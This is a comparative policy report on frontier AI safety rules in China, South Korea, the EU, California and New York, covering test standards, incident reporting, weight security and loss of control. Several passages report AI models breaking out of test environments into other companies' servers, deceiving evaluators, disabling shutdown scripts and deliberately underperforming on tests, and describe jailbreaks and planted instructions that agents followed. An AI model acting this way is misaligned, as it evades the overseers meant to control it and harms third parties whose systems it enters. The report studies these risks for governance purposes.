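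The main text of the standard sets the 5 per cent limit for data sources and requires at least 90 per cent of the model's output to be free of the listed risks. The sizes of the question banks, the sample sizes and the pass marks for refusals appear only in Appendix B, which is marked "for reference". The whole standard is formally a recommendation, and the appendix figures have the weakest status within it.

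In its introduction to the translation, CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models. The training data rules seem the hardest to enforce. An official can ask a chatbot 1,000 questions in a few days, but can hardly reconstruct how a company sampled thousands of data sources a year earlier.

### What the 31 risks are

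Appendix A of the standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "socialist core values": incitement to subvert state power, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, and anything else the law prohibits. The second covers discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health.

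The third group covers commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or revealing trade secrets. The fourth concerns the rights of individuals, including their health, reputation and privacy. The last applies to services with special safety needs, such as medical information, and covers answers that are seriously wrong or useless.

The minimum numbers of questions add up to 1,130, so a provider with a bank of 2,000 can distribute the other 870 as it likes. If it keeps the same proportions, a random sample of 1,000 questions will look roughly like this:

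| Risk group | Risks | Minimum questions in the bank | Expected in a sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | 400 | 354 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 398 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | 89 |
| Rights of others | 7 | 140 | 124 |
| Special service needs | 2 | 40 | 35 |
| Total | 31 | 1,130 | 1,000 |

### A worked test run

A provider using the smallest samples allowed might have its staff put 1,000 questions from the harmful content bank to the model. If 62 answers contain a listed risk, the pass rate is 93.8 per cent. If software checks the answers to another 1,000 questions and flags 91, the pass rate for that sample is 90.9 per cent. Both rates exceed 90 per cent.

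Staff then ask the model 300 questions that it should refuse and 300 that it should answer. It passes the output tests by refusing 289 of the first set (96.3 per cent, against a minimum of 95) and 12 of the second (4 per cent, against a maximum of 5).

The 90 per cent requirement is an average over all risks, with no minimum for any single one. About 44 of the first 1,000 questions would concern terrorism and extremism. The model could have failed all of them, plus 18 others, and still scored 93.8 per cent. The refusal test gives some protection. If its questions are spread evenly over the 17 risks, about 18 of the 300 concern terrorism, and a model that answered all 18 would exceed the limit of 15.

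The standard's 90 per cent requirement applies to the model's original output, before any other processing, so a provider cannot pass by adding a good filter to a model that would fail without one. Although Chinese law regulates services, this part of the assessment tests the model itself.

The test's 31 risks do not explicitly include biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A provider could include a question about nerve agents under terrorism, national security, other illegal content or harm to people's health. Those four risks make up about 150 questions in the sample, but the provider can fill them all without asking about weapons. About three quarters of the sample falls under the first two groups of risks. Political content in the narrow sense (subversion, national security and image, separatism) accounts for about 130 questions in 1,000.

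The test also records only whether a model gives an unacceptable answer to a question. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what the model could do for a determined person who rephrases the question, breaks the task into harmless-looking steps or removes the safeguards. A model can refuse 96 per cent of bad questions and still have all the knowledge that a weapons maker would want. A failure rate of one in ten may be tolerable for offensive answers, but not for working instructions for a pathogen.

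### Ethics review and the 2026 benchmark

A second Chinese procedure applies earlier, during research. In April 2026 China issued ethics review measures for AI, which build on general research ethics rules from 2023. An ethics committee reviews a project, and if the project is on a special list, the authorities then arrange a second review by outside experts, known as expert re-examination.

The 2023 list names three kinds of AI project:

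- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that involve risks to safety or health.

A general chatbot could fall into the second category and an AI agent that controls industrial equipment into the third. Ethics review can therefore apply to a laboratory that never offers its model to the public, whereas the Interim Measures do not. It is also the only one of these Chinese procedures that involves outside experts before a product exists. But the 2023 list is based on a project's purpose and its influence on people, so a model that could help design a pathogen does not qualify on that ground alone. The rules prescribe no capability test for the experts to use, and they let a project skip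 the second review if another approval procedure already checks its ethics.

In July 2026 China's National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, under the industry ministry, began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark for large models. The centre said existing frameworks did not meet the needs of safety governance (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine automated stress tests with human checks and include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

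The plan lists 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as GB/T 45654-2025. The lists are probably identical, though Chen does not say so, because the centre helped draft the standard. If so, the benchmark will improve how risks are tested without changing which risks are covered. Jailbreak tests would be an advance, because the standard does not require its question banks to include them. However, no dimension of the benchmark is devoted to weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The centre was still looking for partners in July, and its notice, as Chen describes it, does not oblige developers to take the test.

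### The EU: named dangers and outside evaluators

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. The Act does not explain how to do this, but the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives the details. The code is voluntary, but a provider that does not use it may find it harder to prove compliance, according to *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026), a notice from South Korea's AI safety institute (Korea AISI) about its Korean guide to the code.

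A signatory must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

The signatory must also look for other systemic risks its model could create. For each risk, it defines levels in advance, usually by what the model can do, and states which levels it will accept. It then evaluates the model, adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory must take further measures, which can include withholding the model.

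Under the code, evaluators must also try hard enough to bring out a model's full abilities, with at least as much effort as a realistic attacker could manage. This addresses a weakness of fixed question banks, which count a refusal as a pass even if a slightly different prompt would have gotten the model to comply.

Under the code, a signatory must have both its own staff and qualified independent evaluators test the model. It can go without the independent evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches properly and finds nobody qualified. The second exception could become important, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model for biological risk. The signatory includes the results in a report to the Commission's AI Office, which it normally updates at least every six months for its most capable models.

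Like the Korean guidelines, the code largely lets the company decide what level of risk is acceptable. But the company must define that level before it sees the results, and must justify its decision to a regulator that can demand access to the model. These requirements constrain companies much more than the Korean guidelines do, even though South Korea asks for more frequent updates.

### California: write a plan, publish it and follow it

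California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework but does not prescribe any particular test. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it considers the results before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

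SB 53 lets the developer choose its own thresholds and methods but requires it to comply with them once it has published them. If a company promised to test whether each model could help someone build biological weapons, and then released one without that test, it would break the law, whereas before SB 53 it would have broken only a voluntary commitment.

Under this arrangement, a developer that promises less has less to comply with. Publishing the plans is supposed to counteract this by exposing weak ones to customers, researchers and journalists. It probably works better for well-known companies than for obscure ones. It is also probably better at exposing a missing topic than a poorly designed experiment, which outsiders may not be able to recognise from a summary.

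SB 53 does not require outside testing either. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and its own safeguards, and must state in the transparency report for a new model how far outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers can leave these risk assessments out of their reports. The annual audit in the Illinois law is the only mandatory outside check in the three state statutes.

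| | South Korea | China | EU, under the code | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Harm to life, safety and fundamental rights | 31 risks, mostly prohibited or harmful content | Four named systemic risks and any others found | Catastrophic risk |
| Who sets the pass mark | Developer | National standard | Developer, in advance and subject to review | Developer, in a published framework |
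| Outside testing | Not required | Regulator can test the service | Required, with exceptions | Not required, but the developer must disclose its use |
| Repeat assessment | Every quarter | After important updates | Normally every six months for the most capable models | Framework reviewed every year |

### Can the Chinese procedure take in catastrophic risks?

Judging by the standard, critics are right that Chinese testing focuses more on political content than on catastrophic risk. Providers must test for subversion and separatism, but not for weapons or loss of control. Most of the questions, though, concern discrimination, pornography, privacy, copyright and other matters that many governments care about, so it would be wrong to call the test mostly political.

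Defenders of the system reasonably reply that the contents of a test are easier to change than the institutions that run it. Sheehan (2023) made a version of this argument in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, observing that China's early AI rules gave regulators tools they could later use for other purposes. Every large Chinese provider now has question banks, trained reviewers and a working relationship with the regulator. Adding weapons as a thirty-second risk, with the usual 50 questions, would lengthen the smallest permitted bank by 2.5 per cent and would not require a vote in the legislature.

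The record so far only partly supports this reply. The committee behind the standard quickly published its first version, a technical document, in February 2024, about six months after the Interim Measures took effect. That document told providers to watch for AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and for the use of AI to make malware or biological and chemical weapons. The national standard, which followed 14 months later in April 2025, has no such passage, and its list of risks contains nothing on catastrophic harm. The six dimensions of the 2026 benchmark also leave these subjects out. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses them, but it is only guidance.

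A longer list of questions would also be a poor test of these dangers. To test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, evaluators need a simulated network and an agent that can act on it over many steps. Biological tests need specialists who can tell a workable protocol from one that only looks plausible. For loss of control, evaluators have to observe what a model does during long tasks, including when it appears to be unobserved. China could require these tests through its existing filing procedure, probably sooner than a country that has to pass a new statute. But it would have to develop a different kind of test from the one it uses now, and the procedure would still not cover models that a company uses only internally.

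### What independent tests of Chinese models have found

Chinese researchers already do some of this work outside the mandatory assessment. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. It defined a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" as an intolerable level of risk.

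No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Newer models are considerably more capable, so the reassuring results are now weak evidence of safety. The study does show that China has people who can run such tests.

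Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, began publishing regular results in November 2025 through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The first round assessed 50 models from 15 Chinese, American and European developers in four fields: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The risk score in each field combines tests of what a model can do with tests of how well its safeguards hold, so a capable model with weak safeguards scores higher than a weak or well-protected one. The highest score rose in all four fields over the preceding year.

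Unlike the national standard, this design lets regulators assess a model's ability separately from its behaviour. However, the combined score depends on how the designers weight its parts, and public benchmarks can measure a model's knowledge of biology without measuring whether it would help someone succeed in a laboratory.

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks, concentrating on safeguards. R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, against 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested AI agents built on the models by planting malicious instructions in the material they worked with. Agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times as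 likely to follow those instructions as agents using the American models.

CAISI is part of the government of the United States, China's main competitor in AI, and it chose the American models for the comparison. But the gap between 94 and 8 per cent is too large for that choice alone to explain. The result also does not contradict the Chinese pass marks, because a model can refuse 95 per cent of plainly worded questions, as the standard expects, and still comply with almost all of them when a jailbreak is used.

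## Registration, reporting and incident notification

AI laws can require developers to disclose information about frontier models in four ways: registration before launch, submission of safety results, notification of incidents, and publication. China relies mainly on registration, South Korea on submissions to a ministry, and California on publication, while the EU uses all four to some degree.

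### Registration before launch

China has the most demanding registration procedure. A company that wants to open a general chatbot to the Chinese public first applies to the Cyberspace Administration's office in its province. It sends:

- a form describing the model, its training data and the service;
- the security assessment report;
- the agreement that users will accept;
- the rules its staff follow when they label training data;
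- its list of blocked keywords;
- its test questions.

The provincial office checks the documents, usually runs its own tests on the model, and passes the application to the central office in Beijing for a second review. If both offices approve, the service receives a filing number. The process commonly takes months. The word "filing" is misleading because, for the company, the procedure works much like a licence.

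Companies that build an app on a model someone else has already filed go through an easier process that ends at the provincial office. The regulator counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and about 750 a year later, plus more than 400 apps that had used the easier process. If filings continued at the 2025 pace, the number of filed services passed 1,000 in the second half of 2026.

Older Chinese rules also require many companies to enter their algorithms in a public registry and submit a safety self-assessment, as Ng explained in *AI Policy in China*, a talk about Concordia AI's research.

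The EU registers models instead of services. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers plan large training runs in advance, the Commission can hear about a model before it exists. *"중대 사고 시 72시간 내 보고"…美 뉴욕, 첨단 AI 기업 감독 본격화* (김, 2026) reports that New York has begun supervising large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. From 2027, these companies must themselves register with the state and publish their safety policies.

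California and South Korea have no such step for frontier models. The Korean ministry may not learn of a covered model until the developer's first safety submission, which can come up to three months after the developer concludes that the law applies. If a developer wrongly concludes that the law does not apply, it sends nothing, and the ministry could easily miss the mistake.

### What the Korean ministry receives

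For the results that developers must submit under Article 32, the September 2025 draft of the safety notice set a timetable, which Baker Botts summarised:

- within three months of confirmation that the system is covered;
- within one month of a material change or the discovery of a new risk;
- within seven days of a serious incident;
- once a year after that.

The draft guidelines published with it supplied forms and examples, and the final guidelines of January 2026 also cover the submission procedure, according to Digital Policy Alert. A complete submission would cover the developer's risk assessments, countermeasures and system for handling incidents. Eichen describes quarterly updates, but the 2025 draft required a submission only once a year unless something changed. Developers cannot be sure which schedule will apply until the ministry finalises the notice.

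Foreign companies without an office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if they exceed any of three limits: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in the previous year, revenue of 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of one million daily users in Korea. According to Cooley, the representative is legally responsible for answering government inquiries and for safety reports. Since the models most likely to exceed 10^26 FLOP are American, much of what the ministry receives under Article 32 would probably come through these representatives.

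Signatories of the EU code send their model reports to the AI Office privately. In California, large frontier developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This duty is narrow, but it gives a public authority regular information about models the public may never see.

### Incidents under Korean law

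South Korea's AI Basic Act sets no deadline for reporting a safety incident. Article 32 requires monitoring and responding to incidents, but does not expressly require a separate report when an incident happens. The reporting duty comes from the draft safety notice of August 2026. The ministry does not appear to have issued a final version by early December, so no Korean deadline specific to AI incidents is binding yet.

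The draft defines an AI-related safety incident as a case in which a malfunction or similar cause turns a risk into actual harm, or seriously harms public safety. The company would report to the ministry in three stages, which BSA sets out:

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, it reports that the incident has occurred.
2. Within seven days of the first report, it describes its initial response.
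3. Within 15 days of the first report, it explains the cause, the scale of the harm, what it has done about the remaining risk and how it will prevent a recurrence.

BSA says the 24-hour deadline is out of step with the EU and California. For the EU, it cites the deadlines in Article 73 of the AI Act, which apply to high-risk systems such as recruitment software, not to general-purpose models. The code of practice is a better comparison and allows between two and 15 days, so BSA's conclusion still holds. However, Korean law already gives online service providers 24 hours to report a hack to the ministry or the Korea Internet and Security Agency (KISA), and gives organisations that leak personal data 72 hours to tell the privacy regulator or a designated agency.

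BSA also wants the reporting period to start only when the company has confirmed an incident. This would protect companies from reporting false alarms, but it would let them delay a report by investigating slowly. A short first report that allows for uncertainty, followed by a fuller one, would solve the same problem without the delay. BSA's objection to the deadline for the final report is stronger. Fifteen days is very little time to find out why a large model behaved as it did, and the EU code gives companies 60 days after resolving the incident. The draft also leaves unclear whether the developer or the company running the service must report, although often only one of them will know what happened.

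Fast incident reporting helps only if someone acts on the reports. *두 달 전 신고했는데 조사 시작도 안해* (최, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24, describes a company that reported a hack in September and had heard nothing by December. KISA takes one to four months on average to analyse the cause of an attack and help prevent another. Reports more than doubled from 1,142 in 2022 to 2,383 in 2025, while the staff doing this work grew from 25 to 37. Few AI models are covered, so their incidents would add little to the total, but handling them would require specialists whom other agencies and companies also want to hire.

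### China's cybersecurity incident rules

China's main deadlines come from general cybersecurity rules. The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures took effect on 1 November 2025 and apply to organisations that run networks in China or provide services over them. They cover harm to networks, information systems or data, whether it results from an attack, a human mistake or a software fault. An annex grades incidents by several criteria, including these two:

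| Level | People whose personal data leaks | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Especially major | 100 million or more | 100 million yuan or more |
| Major | 10 million or more | 20 million yuan or more |
| Relatively major | 1 million or more | 5 million yuan or more |
| General | Fewer | Less |

Separate thresholds apply to outages of important systems and to the wide spread of illegal content through hacked sites. Organisations must report incidents rated "relatively major" or above. Operators of critical infrastructure must tell their sector regulator and the police within one hour. Central government bodies have two hours to report, and most other organisations have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office. Each must also send a full account within 30 days of finishing its response.

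An AI company would therefore have to report a leak of conversations from a million users, or an attack that cost it 5 million yuan. It would probably also have to report the theft of a leading model's weights, since training such a model costs far more than 5 million yuan. But a chatbot that gave someone working instructions for a pathogen, or a model that deceived its testers, would not cause a cybersecurity incident in this sense. The Interim Measures on generative AI add only a duty to report illegal content to the authorities, with no deadline in hours.

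TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published guidelines on AI emergency response in September 2025. They divide incidents into harmful content, data security (such as leaks and poisoned training data) and cyberattacks (such as tampering with a model). A company assigns each incident one of four severity levels based on the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security would be at the highest level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data would be one level below.

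The voluntary guidelines advise companies to prepare response teams and hold drills, monitor the model's inputs and outputs, contain an incident by suspending or retraining the service, and review their response afterwards. Companies should also notify regulators of significant incidents. AI Safety in China notes that the text mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and loss of control not at all. The guidelines matter for frontier safety because a company could also use its trained response team and its contact at the regulator for other kinds of incidents.

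On 3 November 2026, an official of China's economic planning agency said that AI developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative (ifeng, 2026, *中国给AI装上“安全阀”*). The official did not say whether this would become a legal duty or who would receive the disclosures.

### The deadlines compared

| Rule | Incident | First report due | Recipient |
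|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Same |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |
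| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| South Korea, draft safety notice (not binding) | AI-related safety incident | 24 hours | Ministry of Science and ICT |
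| South Korea, existing hacking rules | Hack of an online service provider | 24 hours | The ministry or KISA |
| China, cybersecurity measures | Relatively major incident or worse | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Sector regulator and police, or provincial cyberspace office |

The EU deadlines run from the moment the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider then updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. A provider that has not signed the code must follow the AI Act itself, which requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no specific number of days.

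China has the shortest reporting deadlines and California the longest, but the definitions of an incident matter more. BSA's comments to the Korean ministry summarise California's four kinds of critical safety incident: harmful theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deception provision is unusual because it applies before anyone is harmed. The Korean draft and the Chinese measures both require some harm, so a developer that stopped its model just before it attacked a hospital would not have to report it under either.

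### An escaped model: one case under five sets of rules

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without permission during testing. According to ifeng, Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 evaluations and found that Claude had broken into other organisations' systems three times, using methods such as exploiting weak passwords.

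Suppose something similar happens in January 2027. A large American developer is testing an unreleased model on hacking exercises. The model leaves the test environment, guesses a password on another company's servers and copies the names and email addresses of 20,000 customers. Nobody is hurt, and the model's weights are not moved. The developer discovers the intrusion at 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January. For the Korean row, we assume that the draft notice is binding by then and that the model is covered.

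| Rules | Is a report due from the developer? | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Probably, if the developer plans to release the model in the EU and the breach counts as serious | AI Office | Saturday 16 January |
| California | Only if the model also deceived the developer in a way that showed higher catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 26 January |
| New York | Probably only in the same circumstances | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on Thursday 14 January |
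| South Korea | Probably | Ministry of Science and ICT | 9 a.m. on Tuesday 12 January, then 19 and 27 January |
| China | No | Nobody | No deadline |

The EU result depends on whether the exemption for research and testing before market release covers this intrusion, as the developer could argue. But the Commission's guidelines treat development before launch as part of a covered model's life cycle, and a test that reaches someone else's servers is no longer purely internal. The argument is weak if the developer intends to sell the model in Europe, and much stronger if the developer will never release the model.

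The incident was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, and nobody took the weights. Deception is the only remaining ground for a report under the law. If the model had hidden its activity from the developer's monitoring, the developer would have to decide whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception that an evaluation was designed to bring out, but this exercise tested hacking, so the exclusion probably would not apply. A model that broke out openly would trigger no report, which is a serious gap in a law written with loss of control in mind.

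The broad Korean definition works better here because it extends to privacy, so copying customers' data could count as a realised risk. The vagueness that BSA criticises would bring the case within the rule. But a developer could still object that it had not yet provided this model to anyone, or that the incident had no effect in Korea.

If both companies were Chinese, the leak of 20,000 people's data would be well below the reporting threshold of one million, and the financial loss would probably be below 5 million yuan. In a larger case, the hacked company would have four hours to report. The developer's duty would be unclear, because the measures deal mainly with harm to an organisation's own network and data, and the Interim Measures do not cover a model before its public launch.

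General hacking laws thus put the duty to report mainly on the victim, who may be the last to find out, even though the developer has the logs and knows what its model did. Kim Myung-joo, head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, wants a procedure for Korea to receive information about foreign incidents that harm Korean users. Kim argued in an interview (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*) that investigators need records of both the instructions and the AI's actions to tell whether the user or the model was at fault.

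Australia has already had to rely on a developer to report an incident. Its government said OpenAI told it in September 2026 that an AI agent had broken into a government website, but it considered the information inadequate. The government now plans to make incident reports compulsory, 김 reported. In the United States, a White House task force instead recommended in November that federal agencies ease their policies on liability for cybercrime to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents, according to 강 (2026), in *美 백악관, AI 사고 자진신고 기업에 규제 책임 완화 권고*. Such an incentive could bring in reports of near misses that no statute covers, but a company worried about its reputation could still keep quiet.

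### What the public sees

California's developers publish the most, in safety frameworks and transparency reports, and New York will require similar documents. Incident reports in California remain confidential, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary without company names.

In the EU, providers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission keeps a public list of models with systemic risk. Signatories of the code publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. European regulators therefore receive more information than Californian regulators, though the public may have access to less of it in Europe than in California.

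China publishes lists of filed services with the provider's name, the province and the filing number. An app must show its users which filed model it runs on. This lets anyone check whether a chatbot is legal, but the regulator does not publish the test results behind the filing.

South Korea does not require developers to publish their Article 32 submissions. Under the draft rules of September 2025, however, operators of high-impact AI were to post online the main points of their risk management plans and the name and contact details of the person responsible. The public could therefore learn more about the safety plan for a recruitment tool than about the one for a frontier model. The AI Safety Institute already receives examples of AI errors and risks from 80 volunteers, and it plans to open a portal where the public can report harm, in early 2027 at the earliest. These channels can reveal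 problems with products but not what happens inside a laboratory.

### Protection for employees who report risks

Only an employee is likely to know that a company has skipped a test or hidden an incident. California's SB 53 provides the most specific protection. It prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it on what they have done about the report. Because the protection covers only safety staff, an engineer on another team who notices the same problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's general law protects employees and contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting an illegal act or a substantial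 danger to the public.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and an employer that punishes someone after a report must prove that it had another reason. The AI Office also accepts anonymous reports. However, the directive protects only people who report breaches, so someone worried about a dangerous but lawful practice has less protection than a safety employee in California.

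No article heading in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's edition of the AI Basic Act mentions whistleblowers. Korea's general Public Interest Whistleblower Protection Act covers people who report breaches of the statutes listed in its annex, so protection for an AI company's employee depends partly on whether that list includes the AI Basic Act. In China, the Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report conduct that endangers network security and requires the authorities to keep the person's identity confidential. The State Council called in 2019 for rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations or major hidden dangers, but this was a policy instruction to government departments. Clauses on AI whistleblowers exist only in scholars' drafts, so a researcher in a Chinese laboratory who thought an unreleased model was dangerous would have no AI-specific law to rely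 on.

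## Security, open-weight release and loss of control

A legal requirement of "security" for frontier models can refer to three duties. A developer may have to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft, because anyone who copies them has the model. It may have to prevent misuse, such as a customer using the model to write malware. Or it may have to keep the model under human control, so that it does not evade monitoring, resist shutdown or break into other systems.

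The duties overlap. For example, a cap on how much data can leave a server obstructs both a thief and a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere. A developer that publishes its weights deliberately gives up protection against theft and loses much of its power to prevent misuse.

| | Theft of weights | Misuse | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including weapons and cyberattacks | Same duty; the code of practice names loss of control |
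| California | Large developers publish and follow their own security practices for unreleased weights | Same approach, for catastrophic risk | Same approach, including models that evade oversight inside the company |
| South Korea | No express duty | Part of the general duty to reduce risks | Part of the general duty, but not named |
| China | No duty specific to AI models; general cybersecurity law applies | Binding rules for public services, mostly on content; guidance on weapons and cyberattacks | Guidance only |

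### Protecting the weights

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for a model with systemic risk and for its physical infrastructure, such as the servers that hold it. The code of practice explains some of what "adequate" means. A signatory states which attackers its defences should withstand, and these must include at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. It also encrypts stored weights, limits who can access them and tests its defences. The code treats the model itself as a possible insider that could try to copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage the company's work.

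These commitments last until the developer securely deletes the weights or publishes them. They do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. The exemption is sensible, since a thief would gain little, but it means that each time a company releases a stronger open-weight model, the code stops requiring this protection for closed models weaker than it.

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large frontier developer must describe in its safety framework how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by outsiders or its own staff. The law sets no minimum level of protection. It also lets the developer redact the published version to protect trade secrets or its own cybersecurity, which is reasonable but leaves outsiders little basis for judging its security. The state can still enforce the commitments in the framework.

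South Korea's Article 32 does not mention model weights. The ministry's guidelines tell developers to look for security vulnerabilities, so a careful company would probably include theft of the weights in its risk assessment. But the draft safety notice defines risk as harm to life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and a stolen model causes such harm only when someone uses it. Neither the Act nor the draft notice sets a level of protection against theft.

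China's general cybersecurity and data laws cover developers' networks, but no rule requires stronger protection for more capable models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that officials meeting with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. This might deter an employee from selling a model, but it would not set a security standard for the developer.

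### China's safety framework, from version 1.0 to 3.0

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the Chinese document that deals most directly with all three dangers. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has published a new version every September since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Every version is non-binding, and no company can be fined for ignoring it.

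In the first version, TC260 presented loss of control as a distant possibility, writing that future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In version 2.0, from September 2025, TC260 added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a governance principle, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) recounts.

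TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, treats loss of control as a present problem. Its safety risks of models themselves include ordinary faults such as invented facts, but also acquiring system permissions without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions. A box of examples describes models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately underperformed once they recognised a test, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface adds a longer-term concern that self-improving AI could advance beyond humans' ability to predict and control it.

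| Subject | Version 2.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future leap in intelligence, followed by self-replication and a search for power | Also deception, resistance to shutdown and escapes from tests, with reported cases |
| Cyberattacks | AI as a tool for attackers | Also agents that start attacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task |
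| Agents | No separate category | A separate category with four groups of risks, and an annex on managing them |
| Open-weight models | Criminals could train "malicious models" from them; flaws could spread to products built on them | Users can remove safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy |
| Practical measures | More than 30 guidelines, including version rollback | Guidelines for development, deployment, operation and use |

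Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the first two versions already covered the spread of knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons. The preface to version 3.0 concentrates on cyberattacks, which TC260 expects to upset the balance between attack and defence. But days before the release, AI Safety in China reported that the regulator had flagged both loss of control and the biological risks of AI. In the chapter on governance principles, TC260 also calls for work on shared norms for catastrophic risks.

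The new category for agents covers four things that can go wrong:

- an agent has too many permissions, or someone steals its credentials;
- it misunderstands its goal, or an attacker substitutes another one;
- it relies on a tool that someone has tampered with;
- its stored memory is false, poisoned or stolen.

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the change in a state television interview (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Wen said that earlier internet rules dealt with behaviour that people carried from the physical world into the virtual one, whereas an agent's online actions can now have effects in the physical world.

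Version 2.0 included kill switches. Its measures for developers also included version rollback, which means returning to an earlier version of a model when a new one causes problems. Both are useful when the developer runs the model on its own servers. If a new version of a chatbot starts helping users attack websites, the company can restore last month's version for everyone within hours. It cannot replace copies on other people's computers, and version 3.0 lists this lack of global repairs as a weakness of open models.

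For open-weight models, version 2.0 offered little beyond closer assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others, a measure that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found unsatisfying. Version 3.0 goes further by setting out prohibited conduct in downloading and using open models, according to the interviewer in a fuller transcript of the same programme, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). These "red lines" are still in a guidance document, and they are addressed to users, who are the hardest to supervise.

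### What has passed into standards

Wen said regulators can measure a company against the framework even though it is not mandatory. Standards are the more reliable route to legal effect, and TC260 writes those too.

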